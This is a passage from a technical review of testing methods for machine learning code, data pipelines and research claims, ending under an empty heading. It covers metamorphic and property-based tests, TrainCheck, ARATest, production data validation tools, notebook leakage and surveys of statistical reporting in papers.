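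They measured the detection rate by planting bugs with a tool that makes small changes to code, such as replacing a plus with a minus. The relations exposed 20 of 28 bugs, or 71%. These included all 12 bugs in two versions of an SVM program, but both versions had the same six bugs, each of which made the program read labels from the wrong column. Counting those six once gives 14 of 22, or 64%.

In ResNet, the relations exposed eight of 16 bugs. One of the eight reversed the sign of the penalty on large weights, which made the test loss differ greatly between image orientations. The relations missed all four bugs that changed the network's architecture. A network with the wrong architecture still works, so it can satisfy the same relations as the intended one.

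The approximate relations also needed a threshold, so Dwarakanath and colleagues flagged a program if the standard deviation of its test loss across the changed versions exceeded 9. The standard deviation never exceeded 4.8 for correct code, but two of the bugs barely crossed the threshold, at 9.1. The experiments took about 163 days of computing time, even with a tenth of the training data. The two relations that rescale and normalise test images require no retraining, and they exposed two of the eight bugs, including one that the other relations missed.

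### Property-based tests

A property-based test checks a general rule, called the property, on many inputs produced by code called the generator. An input that breaks the rule is a counterexample. A metamorphic relation can serve as the property.

Property-based testing is well suited to data loaders, which pass training examples to the model in batches. One property to test is that a full pass delivers every example exactly once, with its own label. The test generates datasets and batch sizes. If the loader wrongly drops incomplete batches, a dataset of one example with a batch size of two is a counterexample. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou et al., 2025) describes a similar bug in the code that prepares inputs for the Pixtral model. When given several items, the code returned only the first, so much of the data went unused in training. A test that generated a batch of two would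 have exposed the bug.

A property-based test of a metric could check that the score doesn't depend on the batch size. Some programs calculate accuracy for each batch and average the results. With three examples and a batch size of two, a model that gets the first two right and the third wrong would score 50% (the average of 100% and 0%) instead of 67%.

Code that processes examples in batches can easily let one example affect the output for another. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) tests for this by replacing one example in a batch and checking that the outputs for the others stay the same. The test exposed a bug in a widely used implementation of the image model GCViT, in which the prediction for an image depended on the other images in the batch. Tests like this need a small tolerance because rounding can depend on the order of operations.

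Random tensors are often invalid inputs because an operation may require, for example, two arrays to have matching sizes. In *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026), on average at most about 17% of the generated inputs satisfied such requirements. In *Constraint-Guided Unit Test Generation for Machine Learning Libraries* (2025), Krodinger, Hajdari and colleagues gave a test generator the requirements listed in the libraries' documentation. This raised code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, by up to 63.9%. Higher coverage gives the tests a chance to find more bugs but doesn't mean that they do.

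### Checks on the first batches

Some checks compare a model's initial loss with a value that researchers can calculate in advance. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. An untrained network with C classes should give each a probability of about 1/C, so its loss should start near ln C, which is about 2.30 for ten classes.

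A very different starting value suggests a mistake in the loss or the initial weights, but some correct models also start with overconfident predictions. Gwardys found this in widely used implementations, and the library issues a warning instead of a failure.

A model that has already been trained should start near its known loss. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a case at Amazon in which the loading code swapped the rows and columns of some square weight matrices in the language model gpt-oss-20b, which left their dimensions unchanged. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell, and the run passed checks that tested only for stable training.

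*A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* recommends the one-batch check as a test of whether a model can learn at all. The check can also reveal errors that don't show up in the initial loss. For example, many loss functions automatically apply softmax, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, so a programmer who also puts it in the model applies it twice. An untrained ten-class network with this bug still starts near the expected loss of 2.30. But even if the first softmax gives the right answer a probability of 1, the second lowers it to e/(e + 9), or 0.23. The loss therefore can't fall below 1.46, however long the network trains on the batch.

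TU Berlin's *Common Debugging Patterns* describes a test that trains a network on the same batch for 1,000 steps. If the loss doesn't approach zero, it suggests checking the loss function, the output's shape, the learning rate and whether the code has cut off the gradients. *dropout overfit sanity check* (2026) warns against automatically turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. A network can also memorise a batch with wrong labels, so passing this test doesn't show that the data are correct.

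In a constant-input run, where every input is zero, the model can learn only how common each class is. With ten equally common classes, the loss should stay near 2.30. If 90% of the examples belong to one of two classes, a model that ignores its inputs can reach 90% accuracy and a loss of 0.33. A run on the real inputs has to beat those figures.

Gwardys combined 18 checks, including the initial-loss and one-batch checks, in a library that usually takes about a second per model. On 191 models from families not used in its development, the library detected 78% of planted bugs, compared with 40% for an older library's checks and 48% for a tool that monitors training.

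The library would detect a far smaller share of the bugs that programmers report than of the planted ones. Of 46 real bugs, 28 from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 18 from a collection of silent training errors, only six (13%) were of a kind that a test before training could detect. The planted bugs were all faults in the model or its training step, while many real ones arise elsewhere, for example in communication between processors.

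### Rules inferred from healthy runs

Some bugs appear only during training. In 2022, developers were training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, on 384 graphics processors. Some layers were copied across several processors, and the copies should have stayed identical. A bug limited the size of updates to these layers on only one processor, so the copies drifted apart. The loss looked normal, and the problem went unnoticed for ten days.

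TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang and colleagues built, looks for such errors by learning rules from programs that work.

1. Record the function calls and weight changes in a few example programs.
2. Propose rules from templates, such as "these values should be equal" or "this call should always change the weights".
3. Compare each rule with the recordings and look for a condition that separates the cases where it held from those where it didn't.
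4. Discard rules without such a condition, and check the others while a new program trains.

Step 3 allowed TrainCheck to learn the rule that BLOOM's training broke. In the recordings, the rule that weights should be equal across processors failed 38 times for every time it held, and a filter based on frequency would have discarded it. But it always held for layers marked as copied and not split, so TrainCheck kept it with that condition. A recording from two processors was enough to learn the rule.

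Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step of the error's first effect. Tools that monitored the loss, accuracy and similar signals together detected only two. The two errors TrainCheck missed were a miscalculated number of training steps, which made a program stop early, and a fault in saving the model. When its examples were five randomly chosen tutorials instead of closely related programs, TrainCheck detected an average of 76% of the 18 errors.

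The false-alarm rate on programs without known bugs was below 2% when the rules came from five or six examples, and below 5% with two or three. These rates appear to be percentages of rules, not programs. Six examples can produce about 3,000 rules, so a 2% rate could mean 60 false alarms for one program. The researchers reduced the set to about 100 rules because checking all of them was impractical and many were redundant or covered well-tested functions. In one investigation of a real bug, TrainCheck reported 100 broken rules. Of these, 48 were irrelevant but easy to dismiss, because many came from features of the example that the new program didn't have.

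Rules learned from working examples may not cover a newly released model with new kinds of layers. Wen and colleagues instead compare each part of training with a trusted reference, such as the model's official code. Across five models and three training frameworks, they found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed whole-run checks. When they compare gradients, they allow differences of up to four times the measured noise. This margin is narrow, since runs without known defects stayed below 3.5 times the noise and runs that failed because of a known defect reached at least 4.35 times the noise.

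### Written claims as tests

A paper can misdescribe its results even when its code is correct. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) applies property-based testing to the sentences in papers. Its library, ARATest, starts from a structured record that links each of a paper's claims to its evidence. An AI agent translates a claim into a declaration that specifies the quantities to compare, the cases the claim covers and how to treat rounding. Ordinary code, not a language model, then checks the declaration against the paper's tables and decides the verdict.

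In one example, a paper claims that a new measure predicts accuracy on unfamiliar images better than the usual measure on four named datasets. The table includes a fifth dataset, where the usual measure does better (0.980 against 0.582), but the paper explicitly excludes it from the claim. A test of the whole table would wrongly reject the claim, so the declaration lists the four datasets.

The verdict on a claim about every case in a set is *violated* if any case fails, *holds* if all of them pass, and *inconclusive* if no case fails but at least one cannot be decided from the evidence.

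He and colleagues tried this on 243 claims from 33 records, mostly of machine learning papers. A second AI agent judged 55 of the declarations faithful to their claims, and ARATest could connect 54 of those to evidence. Of these 54 claims, 32 held, eight were violated and 14 were inconclusive.

Two of the eight violations exposed errors in published papers, which the authors confirmed. One paper stated that its method trained a model 8.4 times as fast as a competitor, but the times in its table were 5,128.3 and 592.1, a ratio of 8.66. The stated figure matched an earlier version of the table. The other paper reported average gains of 3.14 and 0.97 points, but the gains calculated from its table were 2.44 and 0.91. Readers could easily miss these errors because the papers didn't print the correct figures.

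Two more violations were smaller mismatches in the sources. The remaining four came from converting papers into records, which had swapped two columns in one case and recorded cautious claims as stricter than they were in two others. These four, half of the total, were false alarms about the original work, and someone had to check the sources to identify them.

Rounding caused half of the inconclusive verdicts. One claim reported a gain of 21.8 points, from 57.3 to 79.1. Each score could be off by 0.05, so the difference could be off by 0.1, which is too much to confirm a gain stated to one decimal place.

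### Why most claims stayed untested

ARATest could not connect 189 of the 243 claims to a complete test. Of these, 123 needed a different method of verification, such as a proof for a theorem or further experiments for an explanation of why a method works. Another 49 were too unclear to translate into a definite test, 16 lacked usable evidence, and one required an experiment that the researchers hadn't run for this part of the study.

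With only basic comparisons, such as "A beats B on every dataset", ARATest could connect 17 of the 243 claims to evidence. Adding checks of specific numbers and counts, and better ways of reading the sources, raised this to 54. But He and colleagues designed these additions using the same claims, so the share could be lower for new papers.

### Seeded errors in tables

He and colleagues also planted 553 errors in the tables of two papers. Each changed one or two numbers so that a comparison the claim relied on no longer held. They gave the same evidence to ARATest and to a language model, with and without a calculator. Some errors produced identical inputs, which left 504 distinct cases.

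| | ARATest | Language model | Language model with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors identified (of 553) | 553 | 342 | 319 |
| Correct verdicts (of 504) | 504 | 458 | 385 |
| False alarms (of 19 sound cases) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average time per check | 1.7 s | 15.1 s | 16.8 s |

The experiment's design makes ARATest's perfect score less surprising. The researchers kept only errors that made the claim false under the declared rule, and ARATest received that rule in a form it could calculate directly. The experiment didn't test whether an agent would write the right rule. The absence of false alarms in only 19 sound cases is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%.

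In 127 of its 211 misses, the language model correctly found that the claim was false but pointed to a different contradiction in the table. Adding these to the 342 errors it caught, it recognised a false claim for 469 of the 553 errors, or 85%. The calculator probably didn't make the model worse at arithmetic. The model used it in only 44 cases, and in 37 of those the exchange exceeded a length limit and stopped.

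### New runs of published code

A check of existing tables can't show whether a result would occur again, so ARATest can also have an agent rerun a paper's code with new seeds or a different data order and apply the same declaration to the new results. Of six such tests on two papers' code, four held and two were inconclusive. Each test included controls. In one, shuffling the labels lowered the rate at which a statistical method reported a difference from about 0.21 on the real data to 0.075.

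One of the inconclusive tests showed that a paper and its code used different values for a setting. Using the paper's value lowered the same method's detection rate by 4.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 5.3. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a difference of less than 5 points, but the upper end of the interval was slightly above that limit.

In a larger trial without human review, only seven of 60 scheduled runs produced complete reports, which led to six verdicts of "holds" and five of "inconclusive". On one paper's code, three of the four batches that held had reused a seed or data order from the existing evidence, so they repeated an old result instead of testing the claim on new cases.

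## Data and model validation in production engineering

A company may retrain a model every night on the previous day's data and deploy the new version without anyone looking at the run. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers who maintain models in production and found retraining schedules that ranged from hourly to every few months. One team retrained daily so that it wouldn't have to work out when a model had become outdated.

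A data error can affect users before anyone notices. The data often come from systems that other teams run, and a change there, such as a renamed category, can lower a model's accuracy without stopping any program. According to *Auto-Validate* (He, 2021), large technology companies with many complex pipelines were the first to recognise the need to catch such errors early. (A pipeline is the chain of programs that collects data, trains a model and puts it into service.) *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) compares training a model to compiling a program, where the data are part of the source and so need tests just as code does.

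### A schema and a drift test on taxi data

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that hundreds of product teams at Google used to check several petabytes of data a day. The system relies on a schema, a list of what each column of a dataset should contain. It proposes a schema from existing data, and engineers correct it.

TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, includes a public tool that checks data against a schema. Its tutorial uses records of taxi trips in Chicago. The schema requires every trip to have exactly one payment type from a list of six, such as "Cash" or "Credit Card". A trip fails the check if it has no payment type, or if the type is written as "credit card" in lower case. An engineer then decides whether the data or the schema is wrong. If many trips legitimately lack a payment type, the engineer can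 use one line of code from TensorFlow's guide to lower the share of trips that must have one from 100% to 50%.

Every trip can satisfy the schema even though the mix of payment types has changed. To detect such changes, the system compares the share of each category in two datasets, p and q, and takes the largest difference:

distance = max |p − q|

In TensorFlow's example, the share of taxi trips paid by credit card differed by 2.25 percentage points between the training data and the live data, the largest difference for any payment type. This exceeded the threshold of 1 point, so the system raised an alarm. The system also compared the current batch of trips with the previous one. One taxi company's share had changed by 0.82 points, about eight times the threshold of 0.1 points.

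The distance does not account for sample size. If a third of passengers pay by credit card and each dataset has 1,000 trips, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, so a gap of 2.25 points could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 trips in each dataset, the standard error is 0.21 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. But even at that size, the 0.1-point threshold is only about one standard error for a company with 5% of the trips, so it would often cause false alarms. A significance test does account for sample size, but in very large datasets it flags shifts too small to affect the model. Engineers therefore have to base the threshold on how much change the model can tolerate.

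Training data and live data often differ because separate programs prepare them. One Google team found that a text column was in lower case in the live data but contained capitals in the training data, so the model treated the same word as two different values. Converting the training data to lower case measurably improved the model. Breck and colleagues recommend keeping a sample of live cases, preparing each one with both programs and checking that the values are identical. This test is stricter than comparing shares and needs no estimate of normal variation.

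### Rules for data, splits and releases

Schelter, Lange and colleagues (2018), in *Automating Large-Scale Data Quality Verification*, describe Amazon's Deequ, which lets engineers write "unit tests" for data. In their example, the log of a video service, the rules require that every row has a customer number, that each viewing starts before it ends and that the priority is either "hi" or "lo". In a sample report, only 83.3% of the rows meet the priority rule. Other rules compare new data with earlier data. Engineers get a warning if the number of new rows is more than three standard deviations from its earlier average, and an error if it is more than four. They can also set the pipeline to stop before faulty data reach a model.

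Writing rules for hundreds of columns is tedious, so Deequ can propose them from a sample. Schelter and colleagues tested this on records of 5,180 Twitter users, generating rules from a tenth of the records and checking them on the rest. Of the 20 proposed rules, 18 held. One of the two that failed was a list of permitted languages that lacked rare ones such as Hungarian, but its failure led the researchers to inconsistent entries such as "en-gb" and "en-GB". The other was that no two users have the same number of posts. A classifier that judges such uniqueness rules by the column's name rejected this one, but it also wrongly rejected the rule that screen names are unique.

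*Deepchecks* (Chorev, Tannor and colleagues, 2022) presents a library of the same name that also checks the train-test split and the model. The library has more than 39 checks for tabular data. Before training, it looks for test rows that also occur in the training data and for single columns that predict the answer suspiciously well. After training, it compares the model with a simple one, such as a single decision tree, and searches for groups of cases on which the model does badly.

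Users can attach a condition to each check, such as failing if over 5% of the training rows are duplicates. A check can fail even when there is no error, since someone may have copied rare cases on purpose. Checks can also miss real problems, as when a scan of single columns missed the leak in Korkmaz's cancer study.

Averages can hide a failure in a small group of users. Breck and colleagues give the example of a model whose overall accuracy rises by 1% while its accuracy in one country falls by 50%. Before each release, a script can check that the error for every important group is below 5% and has risen by less than 1 percentage point since the last release. Suppose the error starts at 2% and rises by 0.9 points with every release. Each version passes the comparison with the previous one, but the fourth increase brings the error to 5.6%, which exceeds the fixed limit. A jump from 2% to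 4% in one release would pass the fixed limit but fail the comparison.

These limits form a release gate, an automatic check that a model must pass before release. Many companies first give an approved model to a small share of users, which engineers call a canary release.

### How Google's teams scored

Breck and colleagues turned such checks into a score. Their rubric has 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team with full marks in three sections but no points for monitoring therefore scores 0, which the rubric labels "more of a research project than a productionized system". Scores above 5 are rated exceptional.

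Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams. No single test was used by more than 80% of them, although at least half of the teams ran most of the tests in some form. Comparing training data with live data was among the rarest tests, though they consider it perhaps the most important. It is difficult to set up, and convenience clearly affected which tests teams ran. Canary releases were common because the teams' release software made them easy. One team without such software tried a canary release once and found it so painful that it vowed never to do another.

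The interviews also exposed gaps that the teams hadn't noticed. One team found a thousand lines of untested code that prepared its model's inputs. Another realised that it had no way to detect poor predictions in a single country. Several had assumed that the larger team supplying their data would catch any problem, but that team's checks might not cover what the smaller teams needed.

### Alarms that people ignore

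An automatic check is useful only if someone responds to it. The engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues mentioned false alarms more often than any other problem with data checks. False alarms add up when a system monitors many columns. If 100 independent columns each had a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, there would be at least one false alarm on 63% of days.

One engineer estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and typically ignored most of them. Another reported that colleagues dreaded being on call, and that the company had built a tool to find alerts that people kept ignoring. Some engineers silenced noisy alerts, so they could miss a real drop in performance even if the check was good at detecting one.

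Gradual drift didn't worry most of the engineers, because regular retraining took care of it. They had more trouble with corrupted or missing data, and with correct answers that arrived weeks after the predictions. They typically discovered leakage only after release, when the model had already made wrong predictions for real users.

Later work has tried to improve the precision of alarms, meaning the share that are correct. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (2023) reports that no existing method was accurate enough for Meta's pipelines. Its method summarises each batch of data and compares the summaries. On Instagram data, its precision was 2.1 times that of the baseline. An improvement of that size would raise a precision of 20% to 42%, so most alarms would still be false. *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) derives checks from a pipeline's past data and outperformed a range of commercial tools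 on 2,000 real pipelines.

*DeepFix* (2026) uses language model agents to interpret the reports that Deepchecks produces. This could spare engineers a lot of reading, but the agents still depend on what the underlying checks measure. *DeepFix* doesn't show how many companies run such checks today. The detailed evidence from Google's teams and the interviewed engineers dates from 2017 to 2022, so it is a poor guide to current adoption.

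### Leakage in public notebooks

Some leakage can be detected from the code alone. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for detecting it in notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results and are often used to develop models. The tool uses static analysis, examining the code without running it.

1. Follow each dataset through the code, from loading to training and testing.
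2. Mark operations that combine information from several rows, such as calculating an average, and operations that copy rows.
3. Find the commands that train or test a model, and work out which data each command uses.
4. Give a warning if the training data contain information from the test data (preprocessing leakage), if the two share rows (overlap), or if the code tests repeatedly on the same data and keeps no unused test data (repeated testing).

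The tool can use the order of the commands to detect the textbook mistake of selecting predictors before splitting the data. In Yang and colleagues' example, this mistake gave 76% accuracy on random data.

They collected notebooks from every GitHub project created in September 2021 and ran the tool on those that used machine learning libraries it supports.

| Notebooks | Number | Preprocessing leakage | Overlap | Repeated testing | Any |
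|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107,603 | 12.3% | 6.5% | 18.5% | 29.6% |
| Popular | 920 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 15.9% | 20.9% |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 3.9% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 16.2% |
| Course assignments | 7,576 | 13.9% | 7.4% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

Leakage is possible only in the roughly 71% of notebooks that train or test a model, and the tool flagged about 42% of those. In two competitions on the website Kaggle, 56% of notebooks had preprocessing leakage. Competitors receive the test inputs without the answers and often merge these inputs with the training data before processing both.

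Yang and colleagues measured the tool's accuracy on a sample of 100 notebooks that they labelled by hand, 94 of which the tool could process. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were correct, but it detected only 68% of the 59 cases of leakage in the notebooks. The real share of notebooks with leakage is therefore probably higher than 29.6%, and it was 40% in the hand-labelled sample.

These figures count all faulty procedures, including those that do little harm. When Yang and colleagues experimented with some of the notebooks, leakage often made little or no difference to accuracy. A warning about repeated testing can also be wrong if the developer keeps clean test data outside the notebook. The sample includes homework and hobby projects, so the figures aren't an error rate for published research.

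The tool can't detect a column that gives away the answer, or a split that puts one patient's records in both the training and test sets, because finding these requires knowing what the data mean. Software that keeps preprocessing inside the training step should prevent some leakage, but only 5.5% of the notebooks used it. Of those, 18.1% had preprocessing leakage anyway, often because the software handled only part of the preprocessing.

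### Which checks suit research

Checks on data, splits and leakage carry over well to research, because every project that trains a model needs data and a split. A schema can catch a negative age or an impossible label in a dataset collected only once. Yang and colleagues' tool takes about three seconds per notebook and needs no earlier runs. Some notebook authors already check their data with assertions, lines that stop a program when a condition is false. *Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (2024) suggests using these assertions to write a schema. Researchers can also adapt the comparison of training with live data by checking that their training and test scripts prepare the same example in the same way.

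Drift alarms are less useful in research because they are designed for settings where new data should resemble old data. A researcher with one dataset has no earlier batches to compare it with. A researcher may also test a model on scans from a new hospital because they differ from the training scans, and an alarm would only confirm the difference. A release gate requires a stable task, a fixed measure and a previous version, so it suits a laboratory that keeps updating one model better than a study that introduces a new task.

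Google teams that worked only with images or audio thought many of the data tests didn't apply to them. Breck and colleagues still recommend inspecting the raw data, which can reveal a shortcut such as a background that always accompanies one label.

Production suites are best at detecting leakage and bugs that corrupt data. Testing a model on each group separately can expose some shortcuts. Comparing a model with a simple one gives only limited protection against a weak baseline, since a method can beat a decision tree and still lose to a well-tuned alternative.

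These suites don't cover two of the six kinds of error. One is chance and selective reporting, and the other is credit given to the wrong component. A release gate doesn't retrain the model with new seeds or count the versions that developers discarded. Google's rubric suggests removing input columns one at a time, but this measures the value of each column, not of the method's parts. Companies can often accept these gaps because they need one particular model to work, and they can test it on users. One engineer said in an interview that their company fully deployed a change only if significantly more people subscribed. Researchers who claim that a method works in general rarely have such a test.

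## Surveys of how often papers report variance, significance tests and ablations

Several research groups have counted how many published papers report error bars, significance tests, repeated runs and tuning. The rates vary widely between fields, and none of the groups counted ablations.

### Error bars and significance tests

*NIPS - Not Even Wrong?* (Király, Mateen and Sonabend, 2018) examined 121 papers from the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) that introduced a new supervised learning method. Two reviewers assessed each paper separately, and a third settled disagreements. Of these papers, 32% reported confidence intervals, and only 3% formally compared the new method with a baseline, for example by a significance test. The 32% falls within the range from an older review by Demšar, who found confidence intervals in 19% to 48% of papers each year from 1999 to 2003 at ICML, another leading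 conference.

Significance tests have become rarer in machine translation papers. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, annotated 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 by hand. The share with a significance test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% of papers compared their system with scores copied from earlier papers. These comparisons can be misleading because BLEU, the usual measure of overlap with a reference translation, depends on how software prepares the text. Marie and colleagues got BLEU scores from 25.5 to 27.8 for the same Japanese-to-English translations by changing only that preparation.

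The rate is even lower among papers that introduce tests for language models. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 such papers, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

In medical imaging, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined 221 papers on segmentation, the task of outlining structures such as organs in a scan. Of these, 54.8% reported no measure of variability, and only one gave a confidence interval. Yet 83.3% of all the papers claimed to outperform the best existing methods, so at least 38% made that claim without reporting any variability.

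Significance tests are more common in some neighbouring fields. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found them in 46 of 101 studies. *Assessing Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2026), which used both human and language model assessors, found them in 48.81% of papers, but only 13.69% corrected for multiple tests.

Graph learning papers report error bars most often. Models in this field learn from networks of connected items, such as papers that cite each other. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. The share of papers reporting standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

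### Seeds, tuning and outdated baselines

For *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked authors how they ran their experiments. Studies typically reported four results per model and task, and about half used a different random seed for each experiment. Four runs per method are few, since reliably detecting a gain as large as the standard deviation between runs takes about 16 runs.

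*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* quotes the same survey as finding that 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 88% of the ICLR papers tuned their hyperparameters. Almost half of those that tuned did so by hand, and they typically trained fewer than 50 models in the search. Most also tuned their baselines, though not necessarily with as many trials as the new method.

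*We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) reviewed 85 language processing papers that mentioned both random seeds and neural networks, and classified 48 as using seeds in a risky way. Half of the 48 used a single fixed seed, and the other half compared methods by varying only the seed.

Ritzert also checked whether papers reported the best known scores for older methods. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly better score in an earlier paper. One low score was enough for a paper to be counted, and papers contributed 31 results on average, so this figure overstates the problem. Of the individual results, 16.8% were significantly below an earlier score. Some of these gaps may come from different test conditions, or from chance, since Ritzert compared each result with the best earlier one.

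The largest survey, *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to check 56,800 papers for seven kinds of documentation, such as code, datasets and hardware, but didn't count error bars, significance tests or seeds. The share of empirical papers that linked to their code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. The survey builds on *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), which checked 400 papers by hand and found that they documented only 20% to 30% of the items needed to reproduce their results.

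In the table, a dash means that there is no figure.

| Survey | Papers | Coded by | Repeated runs | Error bars | Significance tests | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundersen and Kjensmo | 400 from AAAI and IJCAI, 2013–2016 | Researchers | – | – | – | Part of "experiment setup" |
| Király and colleagues | 121 from NIPS 2017 | Three researchers | – | 32% | 3% | – |
| Bouthillier and Varoquaux | NeurIPS 2019 and ICLR 2020 | The papers' authors | Typically 4 results per model | – | – | 80% and 88% tuned |
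| Marie and colleagues | 769 on translation, 2010–2020 | Researchers | – | – | At most 65% a year | – |
| Bethard | 85 on language processing, 2015–2021 | One researcher | 24 papers used one fixed seed | – | – | – |
| *Confidence intervals uncovered* | 221 from MICCAI 2023 | Researchers | – | 45%, any measure | – | – |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 language model benchmarks, 2018–2024 | 29 experts | – | 16%, including tests | 16%, including error bars | – |
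| *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* | 101 studies | Researchers | One repetition most common (26 studies) | 32 of 83 | 46 of 101 | – |
| Coakley and colleagues | 56,800 from five conferences, 2014–2024 | Language model | – | – | – | Part of "experiment setup" |
| Ritzert | 885 on graph learning | Language models | – | 36% (2017), about 80% (since 2022) | – | – |

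### Undefined error bars and differing definitions

Some papers report error bars that readers can't interpret. None of the 39 NIPS papers with confidence intervals explained or cited the method used to calculate them. Of the medical imaging papers that gave a standard deviation, 61.7% didn't specify how it was calculated. Suppose a paper reports a score of 0.85 ± 0.10. If 0.10 is the standard deviation across 100 patients, the standard error of the average is 0.01. If it is the standard deviation across three training runs, the standard error is 0.058, and another method that scores 0.80 could easily be just as good.

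An error bar also doesn't imply repeated runs. *PaperCritic* (2026) reports that its model for reviewing scientific papers scored 6.0 points higher than Claude Opus 5, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 11.8. The interval comes from resampling the 100 test papers after a single run, so *PaperCritic* would count in a survey of error bars but not in one of repeated runs.

The surveys also apply different standards of good practice. Bethard classifies comparisons that vary only the seed as risky, because they ignore variation from other settings. Many researchers recommend such comparisons, so another survey might have rated those 24 papers favorably. The thresholds differ too. Ritzert counts a paper if more than 30% of its results have a standard deviation, while Marie and colleagues count a paper if it tests at least one comparison. Demšar found model comparisons in up to 53% of ICML papers in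 a year, far above the 3% at NIPS, but he included informal methods. T-tests alone appeared in only 4% to 16%.

These differences make it unsafe to rank fields by the percentages in the table. Trends within one survey are more reliable, because the definition stays the same.

### Reporting and doing

Surveys of papers measure what authors reported, which can differ from what they did. Marie and colleagues note that some authors may have run a significance test without mentioning it, and they coded such papers as "no". Coakley and colleagues gave their language model only the text of each paper, without figures or supplementary material, so it could have missed error bars that authors put in a supplement.

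Bethard's search probably understates the seed problem. It found only papers containing the phrase "random seed", and authors who never mention seeds may well have used a single fixed one.

Reported rates can also overstate good practice. Király and colleagues recorded whether a paper gave intervals but didn't check the calculation. Coakley and colleagues counted a link to code without checking that it worked.

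Asking authors directly gives a more accurate picture of what they did, but only 35.6% of those contacted at NeurIPS and 48.6% at ICLR replied. Authors who had tuned carefully or repeated their runs may have been more willing to answer, which would make these practices look more common than they are.

Coakley and colleagues estimated how many papers others could reproduce, based on whether the papers shared code and data. An earlier study had reproduced six of seven papers that shared both (86%) and five of 15 that shared only data (33%). Applying these rates to each year's papers gives estimates of 28% for 2014 and 64% for 2024. These estimates are weaker evidence than the count of code links they are based on. The 86% rate comes from only seven papers, so its 95% interval runs from about 49% to 97%. Coakley and colleagues also had to assume that both rates stayed the same for a decade.

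### Errors in the coding

Human coders often disagree. Two experts reviewed each of 46 papers in Bean and colleagues' sample, and their agreement averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes/no question, that would be agreement on about 76% of papers. In the NIPS review, pairs of reviewers agreed fairly well on whether a paper had confidence intervals (0.61 to 0.72), but one pair agreed little more than expected by chance on whether one had a formal comparison (0.19).

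In a check on ten papers, 99.2% of the results that Ritzert's language-model system extracted were correct, but it found only 63.9% of the results it should have found. These omissions don't necessarily bias the share of papers that report standard deviations, but they can hide better scores for older methods, which would make the figures for outdated baselines too low.

False alarms do the most damage when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 papers (2%) ran a certain control, and a language model detects 95% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the others. It would flag 190 papers correctly and 294 by mistake, and report a rate of 4.8%. If the true rate were 80%, the same model would report 77%, which is close enough for most purposes. Researchers who know both error rates can correct the count:

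true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the rare control, this gives (4.84 − 3) / (95 − 3), or 2%. The result is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate, and would be 0.9% if that rate were 4% instead of 3%. Coakley and colleagues checked 160 papers by hand, and a check of that size would measure a false-alarm rate of 3% with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

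### Controls missing from the counts

None of these surveys gives a rate for ablations, shuffled-label tests, comparisons with untrained networks or scans for overlap between training and test data, so we don't know how often authors run these controls. The rates for error bars are a poor substitute because authors may have more reason to run some checks than others. For instance, they may be more willing to run an ablation, which can help promote a new method, than a shuffled-label test, which can only cast doubt on it.

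The closest figure comes from Király and colleagues, who found that only 9% of the NIPS papers they checked reported an uninformed baseline, such as random guessing. They call this very troubling, since a new method and its rivals could all be worse than guessing. That risk is greatest when one class is much more common than the others.

Ritzert's data allow a partial-input control on a whole field after publication. An MLP, a plain neural network, uses the features of each item but not the connections between items, so a graph method should beat it. In 57.3% of the papers that used the Cornell dataset, the best known MLP outperformed every other method the paper reported. Some of those MLP scores are newer than the papers, so the authors couldn't always have known about them, but the result is still a serious objection to using Cornell to test graph learning.

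Rare controls are also hard to count automatically. Coakley and colleagues dropped seven items from an earlier list because nearly all papers got the same answer on them, which left too few examples of the other answer to check the language model's classifications. A survey of shuffled-label tests would probably face the same problem, and would first need a collection of papers known to contain them.

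### Carelessness, cost and large effects

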